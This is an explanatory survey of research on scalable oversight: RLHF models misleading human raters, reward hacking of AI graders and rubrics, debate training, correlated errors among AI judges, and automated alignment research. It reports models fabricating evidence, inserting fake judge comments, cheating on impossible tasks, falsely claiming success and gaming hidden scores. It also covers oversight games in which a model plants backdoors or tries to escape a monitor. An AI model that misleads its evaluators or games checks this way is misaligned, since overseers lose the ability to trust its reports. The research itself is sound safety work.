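A model that fools a small reward model might not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs, both with about seven billion parameters. People then judged 250 answers from each model before training and 250 after, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per reading question and could see the passage. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

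One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model that imitated earlier judgements of arguments about such passages. The other was trained using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

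| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

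The raters had not become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied on their tests, all of which wrong programs often passed. In the reading task, the model got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

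Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading model received only the start of each passage during training, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The trained model could therefore do little except guess and make its guess sound good. When they reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

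They then repeated the training with general preferences, giving both models the full passage and switching to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not be the only reason hacking appeared in the original experiment.

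The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, but they did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. The original raters did have the passage, so their verdicts still show that a model trained to convince a judge that can't check its answers may also convince hurried people who could check them, though not how often ordinary training on human feedback has this effect.

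The flaw in the experiment also resembles the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. A judge who can't follow the statistics in the report on quantitative easing is in much the same position as a reward model that can't see the passage. The comparison fits the model being trained less well, because a capable model may know the right answer and be rewarded for giving it. In the corrected experiment, right answers were learnable and well rewarded, so the model learned to give them.

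*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after it was trained on human feedback. On a set of marketplace tasks, the same training made four kinds of misleading language much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

The effect is stronger when persuasion is the only goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the models went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more on topics outside their training, such as nutrition. Real training seldom rewards persuasion alone, but it comes close when the judge can't check any of the facts.

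Commercial products have had related problems. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that people couldn't rely on it, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in production have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to optimising for feedback from users. They consider feedback from hired annotators a different case, and doubt that Wen's experiment is strong evidence about that case.

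### AI graders as the reward

Developers increasingly use AI graders to reward work that has no answer key. The grader often follows a rubric, a list of criteria written for a specific question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the grading but did not influence training. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

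Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on about 10%. To see what the model was learning, the researchers looked only at criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end of training. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. These are percentages of new credits, whereas the 10% is a percentage of all criteria. The new credits matter most because they are what the model gains from training.

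With the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving, while the one trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, counted implied claims as stated, or accepted statements that matched just the general topic. For example, if a rubric required the report on quantitative easing to name the countries studied and explain why they were chosen, either grader might give full credit for the names alone.

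A rubric can also reward worse answers even when the grader applies it correctly. Three panel members preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 86% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, so they can't be sure the imbalance caused the decline.

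In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge to see which ones a model would find first. The judge added a bonus whenever an answer used certain words, contained a blessing, praised itself or followed a particular format. A small model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

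Models found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in successful answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds in unsuccessful ones. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words had an odds ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning it was more typical of unsuccessful answers, and exploitation didn't begin until step 478. This is a problem for oversight because the biases that models exploit fastest are the ones that look most like signs of quality.

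A late start did not make the damage smaller. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. After training with a judge that favoured self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training.

### Making graders harder to exploit

The most obvious remedy is a stronger grader, which was effective against grading errors in Mahmoud's experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't optimize for one fixed set of criteria. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. Most rubric defects remain whichever criteria are used, so *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics before training, which can be combined with dropout.

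Graders that reason before giving a score also help, but models trained with them can learn to produce answers that fool stronger judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such graders scored well with a stronger "gold" judge that was not used in training, while models trained with ordinary graders did not. The high scores came from answers that exploited the judges. These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge. Improvements measured only by AI judges, including those from rubric dropout, therefore need some other check.

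In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. Even there, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges without special training were easy to exploit on school-level problems.

### What an opponent changes

Most of these judges heard from only one side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared training with and without an opponent in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained some copies of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read, and others as consultants that defended a randomly assigned answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, because the standard version had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

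Training made both kinds of model more convincing. Debaters' win rate against other versions of the debater rose from 31% to 67%, and consultants went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about 50%. Across 433 questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before this training. Its accuracy with consultants did not change, even though they had become more convincing.

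After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. What the debaters learned also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than what the consultants learned. This suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

An opponent can make persuasive tricks, such as a confident tone, less effective. Suppose a judge's impression of a speech is the strength of its evidence plus the effect of any trick. A consultant, who argues alone, wins if this total is high enough, so a better trick can make up for weak evidence. In a debate, the judge compares the two sides' totals. If both sides use the trick equally well, its effects cancel and the side with better evidence wins. Training is then more likely to improve the evidence.

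In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael answers the worry that debate training rewards manipulation by arguing that the opponent could point out the trick. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this happening. Their judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants arguing for opposite answers. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, and to 77% with a debate. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and debates were as accurate when the debaters couldn't reply to each other as when they could.

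Michael also pointed out a gap in this evidence during the talk. A more accurate judge is useful, but the purpose of training is to produce a model that gives better answers. Arnesen's debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate would produce such a model.

### Training a model to solve problems under criticism

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports that debate training improved a model's answers. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward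 was the share of the judge's votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers trained both roles together and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

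Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because an operator without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The debate version also learned more slowly. The researchers had cut its learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in hacking.

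Adding a critic did not always help. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than no critic, and neither did a debate that allowed draws. Without a critic, asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking than showing it one solution.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. A solver that loses either way learns nothing about which answers are correct. The critic always attacks and the solver always defends, so their tricks may not cancel out as they can between two debaters with similar tasks. If a long list of objections sways the judge more than a long defence does, the critic has that advantage in every debate. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably exploit the judge by default,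 and they prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. The limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length, as it might need to for the report on quantitative easing.

The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this had no lasting effect. It often did so early in training. By the end, it rarely conceded and instead quibbled over the wording of problems, because it received more reward when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting it to short answers and no hidden reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, but it did not help a stronger judge. The improvement fits the original theory of debate better than Arnesen's result does.

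Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a less favourable result. According to Kenton's team, Wells's solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton's team suggests the task was too easy. The model could already solve and check most of the problems, and Wells's team had shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both versions of debate on the same problems.

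Recent theory gives another reason why the exact training objective matters. In an example from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), debaters that minimise their worst-case loss lead to many mistakes, while debaters that minimise regret, the shortfall from the best strategy available in hindsight, lead to few. For the debater who responds to a proposed answer, the worst case is an opponent who is always right and can't be refuted. The responder then loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard never looking for errors is as good as any other strategy. Minimising regret avoids this problem because a responder that misses a refutable error does worse than it could have.

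The successful experiments used stories with verified quotations or problems with a single correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect subjective work to be harder, because an AI judge would have more trouble telling a plausible argument from a sound one.

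## What happens when the checkers share the same blind spots?

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to add another one, but a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two AI critics read the report on quantitative easing and many others like it, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both critics miss 1% of the errors (0.1 × 0.1). More generally, if each critic misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

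share of errors that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation ρ between two critics' misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the critics always miss the same errors. If each critic misses 10% of errors (p = 0.1) and ρ = 0.5, then 5.5% of errors get past both critics. The second critic catches only 45% of the errors the first one missed, while an operator who assumed independence would expect 90%.

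Assuming that critics miss errors independently becomes more misleading as the critics get better. If two critics each miss 1% of errors, they both miss the same error 0.01% of the time when their misses are independent, but about 0.5% of the time, or fifty times as often, when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The share of errors that both miss is at least ρp, where ρ is the correlation and p is each critic's miss rate, so at a correlation of 0.5 adding a second critic can at best halve the number of missed errors.

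### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

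Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option will attract almost anyone who doesn't know the answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that question difficulty explained little of the trend. They also corrected for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity is

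κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

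effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. A panel may still be sensible for an operator who has no answer key and so can't tell which judge is best.

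The nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. An operator who sent only the disputed cases to a human would have missed these 29 errors.

Some of the 29 may not be errors. A third of the questions were the ones human annotators disagreed on most, so the models may sometimes have agreed on an answer that a large minority of people also chose. But the nine judges also amounted to about two independent votes on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two AI answers.

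Copies of a single model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of Qwen3 copies had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test. If one critic misses 10% of errors, adding a second with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.95 would only lower the share missed by both to about 9.6%. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have.

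Even a different kind of AI judge may share the same blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a decision model, on grading work against a rubric. When Jev was most confident but wrong, about 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The shared mistakes could come from similar training, from reading the rubric too literally or from disagreement among the human raters, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

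### Judges that favour familiar work

When a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. When the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, it fell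 to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

Similar errors also reduced the benefit of weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model improved more on tasks where its errors differed from its supervisor's.

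Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is hard to measure because the judge's answers may really be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. When they compared how a judge scored its own family with how it scored the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When they instead compared how different judges scored the same family, all four families showed a bias, and Qwen's and Yi's were equal. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did.

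The judges may prefer text they find predictable. They assigned each word of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they assigned a word from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured bias by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the bias.

These four families date from 2024, and some biases have since faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that language-model judges released in 2026 had almost no tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Self-preference seems more persistent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) tested eight judges on medical questions, and every one ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven of the eight still showed this bias without the rubric. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding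 the names does not solve the problem.

Researchers can detect position bias by swapping two answers and seeing whether the verdict changes, but comparing judges with each other doesn't reveal a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found one such bias by comparing AI judges with human raters. The AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

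### How far can true labels correct an AI judge?

An operator who knows that an AI judge is biased can ask experts to label a small sample of answers, measure the bias on that sample and subtract it. To estimate how often a model is right, the operator calculates

corrected score = average AI verdict on many answers + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) on the labelled sample

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) proves a limit on how many expert labels such corrections can save. If r is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²). The paper's main theorem is that r² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels, however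 many verdicts it gives.

The proof is algebraic, but a counting argument gives the intuition. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes, each of which is either a wrong answer it misses or a correct answer it flags. The judge misses every wrong answer it doesn't catch, so to reach 100 mistakes it must flag at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. At most half of its flags are therefore right.

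In the best case, the judge catches all 100 errors and also flags 100 correct answers. The 800 answers it doesn't flag are all correct, but each of the 200 flagged answers has a 50% chance of being wrong. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, which falls from 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) to 0.05 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the operator needs about 56% as many labels as before. As errors become rarer, this share approaches one half but never goes below it.

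In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were often much smaller than this. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a far weaker one.

The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample. In the example above, an operator could need fewer labels by having experts label only flagged answers, but would have to know that the judge had missed nothing. The limit also doesn't hold when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of four.

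The theorem is about measuring how often a model is right, so a weaker judge may still help find individual errors. But if a developer wants to know how reliable a new model is, and the model is better than any available judge, experts will have to do much of the checking.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Even experts can't supply true labels for some questions, such as whether a powerful AI system will behave safely once people rely on it. AI developers increasingly expect AI agents to help answer that question as part of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

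*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents and human researchers study whether the next, more capable model is safe. They combine their findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the assessment is reassuring enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

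The argument depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people are good at it even if they can't state the rule. It is much harder to decide what a model's performance on an honesty test implies about its behaviour elsewhere.

Human researchers also get such questions wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct the mistake because later experiments exposed it. But if a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear evidence might be the harm the deployed model does.

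Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that training AI agents for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Review alone has a similar effect. Suppose a set of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The first reviewer finds 74 of the 100. An equally able second reviewer finds only nine of the remaining 26, because most of those are subtle. If training had already taught the AI agents to avoid obvious errors, even the first reviewer would catch one error in ten.

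Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and in time they may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

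The paper cites developers' own tests from early 2026 as evidence that models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could easily catch these cases because they knew that no honest solution existed. Reviewers of new research usually don't know whether one exists.

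### When ten sound papers give the wrong answer

An assessment can fail even if every paper it uses is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave. Treating the papers as independent would make the assessment far too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe model would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test based on it. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 17%, and passing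 another 90 tests based on the same theory would leave it at about 17%.

These correlations can come from agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, or common methods and assumptions. Some are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same dataset, but others are unknown. Comparing papers in pairs isn't enough, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. An agent could select a few key papers to simplify the task, but people would then have to trust its selection.

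Bowkis and colleagues think debate and recursive reward modelling don't yet solve this problem. Both methods divide a question into parts that are easier to judge, and assume that putting the answers back together is straightforward. In debate, the parts form a deductive argument, so one false step defeats it. But in a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and the conclusion depends on which parts are likely to be wrong together. A debate about the seventh paper might establish that its experiment was sound without anyone asking whether it would fail for the same reason as the third. In recursive reward modelling, helpers could check each of the ten papers correctly and still leave the human to work out how they are related.

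Some of the parts also remain fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a small test model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues still think dividing the question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Debate can help if one debater knows that all ten papers rely on the same theory, because it can say so and the judge may understand the objection. Prover-estimator debate goes further by requiring the estimator to state how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together. But ten subclaims can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and an estimator trained on the same data as the agents may overlook the same connection.

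### How much of this research is ordinary science?

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic. It divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science, such as biology or physics, requires more judgement, but people can check that judgement with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often fail to agree.

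Carlsmith classifies much of alignment research as normal science. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model deceptive by training a model that way and examining it. They can check rival explanations on further models, and inspect and alter a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can study a brain. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate similar work well in other fields. The goal is also more modest than supervising a superintelligence, because the AI agents doing the research only need to match the best human researchers.

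Automated experiments could then improve oversight. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them using the model under an oversight protocol. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a protocol helps people find them.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that experimental work is full of small, fuzzy judgements, such as which behaviours to test and how to interpret a transcript. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about safety assessments. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for automated researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at that step.

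A remaining disagreement is over how much feedback safety research can get. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, contrasts safety research with research that makes AI more capable or profitable. A company can let an agent manage a simulated investment account, then a real one, and learn from each result at limited risk. No one can safely deploy a misaligned superintelligence to find out whether the research on it was right, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. According to the note, how well these work will depend on whether findings about today's models apply to superhuman ones and whether capabilities improve gradually or in sudden jumps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, Carlsmith's analogy with normal science is stronger.

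People could also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. In the example with ten papers, someone who counted them as two independent tests would estimate a 20% probability of scheming, close to the correct 17%. People would lose productivity instead of becoming overconfident, since thousands of papers might count as only a few. But choosing how much to discount the papers requires knowing roughly how closely their errors are related.

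### What happened in three automated research projects

Three small projects from 2026 show some of these difficulties. In each, a team of four to six Claude agents worked on an alignment task, typically for about 16 hours. The teams submitted a couple of hundred results per run, and the system scored each one and posted it on a leaderboard. The researchers also copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were working on.

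In the first project, agents looked for ways to teach a model new concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the supervising researcher thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped using the public test and was optimizing directly for the hidden test that decided the scores. Another had decided that the hidden scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance.

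The third project, which asked for a blog post supported by evidence, went worse. An AI judge scored the submissions, and the agents soon worked out that its scores were noisy. They kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 100 identical submissions should score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

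When the researchers repeated this project with a different Claude model, the agents again pursued high scores that were due to luck. Without being prompted, the agents in both runs calculated what share of the changes to a widely used testing program were written by Claude, and made this their main evidence. Anyone who treated the second run as an independent replication would have counted the same idea twice. Human review also erred by rejecting too much, because the researcher dismissed the second run entirely and later check-ins showed that stretches of it were real work.

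The most successful project had a broken score that nearly every entry quickly maxed out, so the agents devised harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them. The agents did much the same in a second run. This supports Carlsmith's view that agents can do useful experimental work, although their reports became so hard to understand that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

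Three projects by one team can't show how common these problems are. The agents were also competing for scores they had been told to maximise, and in the blog-post project the researchers had specified the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged bad behaviour. The failures are consistent with the concern that reviewers overlook flaws in individual results. None of the projects tried to combine many results into a safety assessment, so they offer no direct evidence about that step.

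### Finding checks that fail differently

Kohli's results suggest that using models from several companies, the simplest way to diversify a panel, achieves little. Checking claims against sources may help more, because a source can contradict all the judges at once, which another judge with the same training is unlikely to do. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests whether a panel's judges tend to miss the same false claims, and checks the panel's riskier approvals against sources.

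*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also adds a signal that doesn't come from a language model, and warns against judging its value by the average number of effective votes. An extra vote can change the outcome only when the panel is nearly evenly split, so a new signal may be valuable in a few close cases while barely affecting the average. It would not help with cases like the 29 questions on which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on a wrong answer, unless it could overrule a unanimous panel.

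In research, the equivalent is replicating a result with different data and methods. Rerunning the same code catches accidents and chance results, but it repeats any false assumption. Agents could list the datasets and assumptions behind each paper so that reviewers can see which papers would fail together. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They propose testing oversight methods on finished research whose results the agents haven't seen. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

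In the example with ten papers, 90 more tests of the same kind would leave the probability of scheming at about 17%, while one test that didn't rely on the shared theory would reduce it to 9%. But researchers would have to notice which assumption the ten papers share before they could design that test.

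## Does oversight keep working as the overseen model pulls ahead?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a protocol at one or a few capability gaps. An operator also needs to know how fast oversight gets worse as the gap widens, because each new AI model tends to be stronger than the last while the people judging it stay the same. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to prevent bad behaviour, and an opponent, usually a more capable model, which tries to get away with it.

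### Rating guards and their opponents

The method relies on Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction:

guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A guard wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, about 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

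Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models play each game as both guard and opponent, and rated each model separately in each role. They compared these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability above some threshold, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known best strategy roughly followed this pattern.

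Oversight depends partly on whether the guard's or the opponent's rating in the game rises faster with general ability. If 100 points of general ability add 50 points to the guard's rating and 100 to the opponent's, a guard that gains as much general ability as its opponent still falls behind in the game.

The researchers tested four games. In Debate, the guard is a judge who chooses between two answers that debaters defend. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent plants a hidden flaw in a program and the guard inspects it. In the role-play Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the target model is 400 points above the first guard in general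 ability.

| Game | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters' rating stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, opponents' rating stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The estimates come from lines fitted to the results and already assume the operator uses the best number of intermediate guards. They fall further as the capability gap grows.

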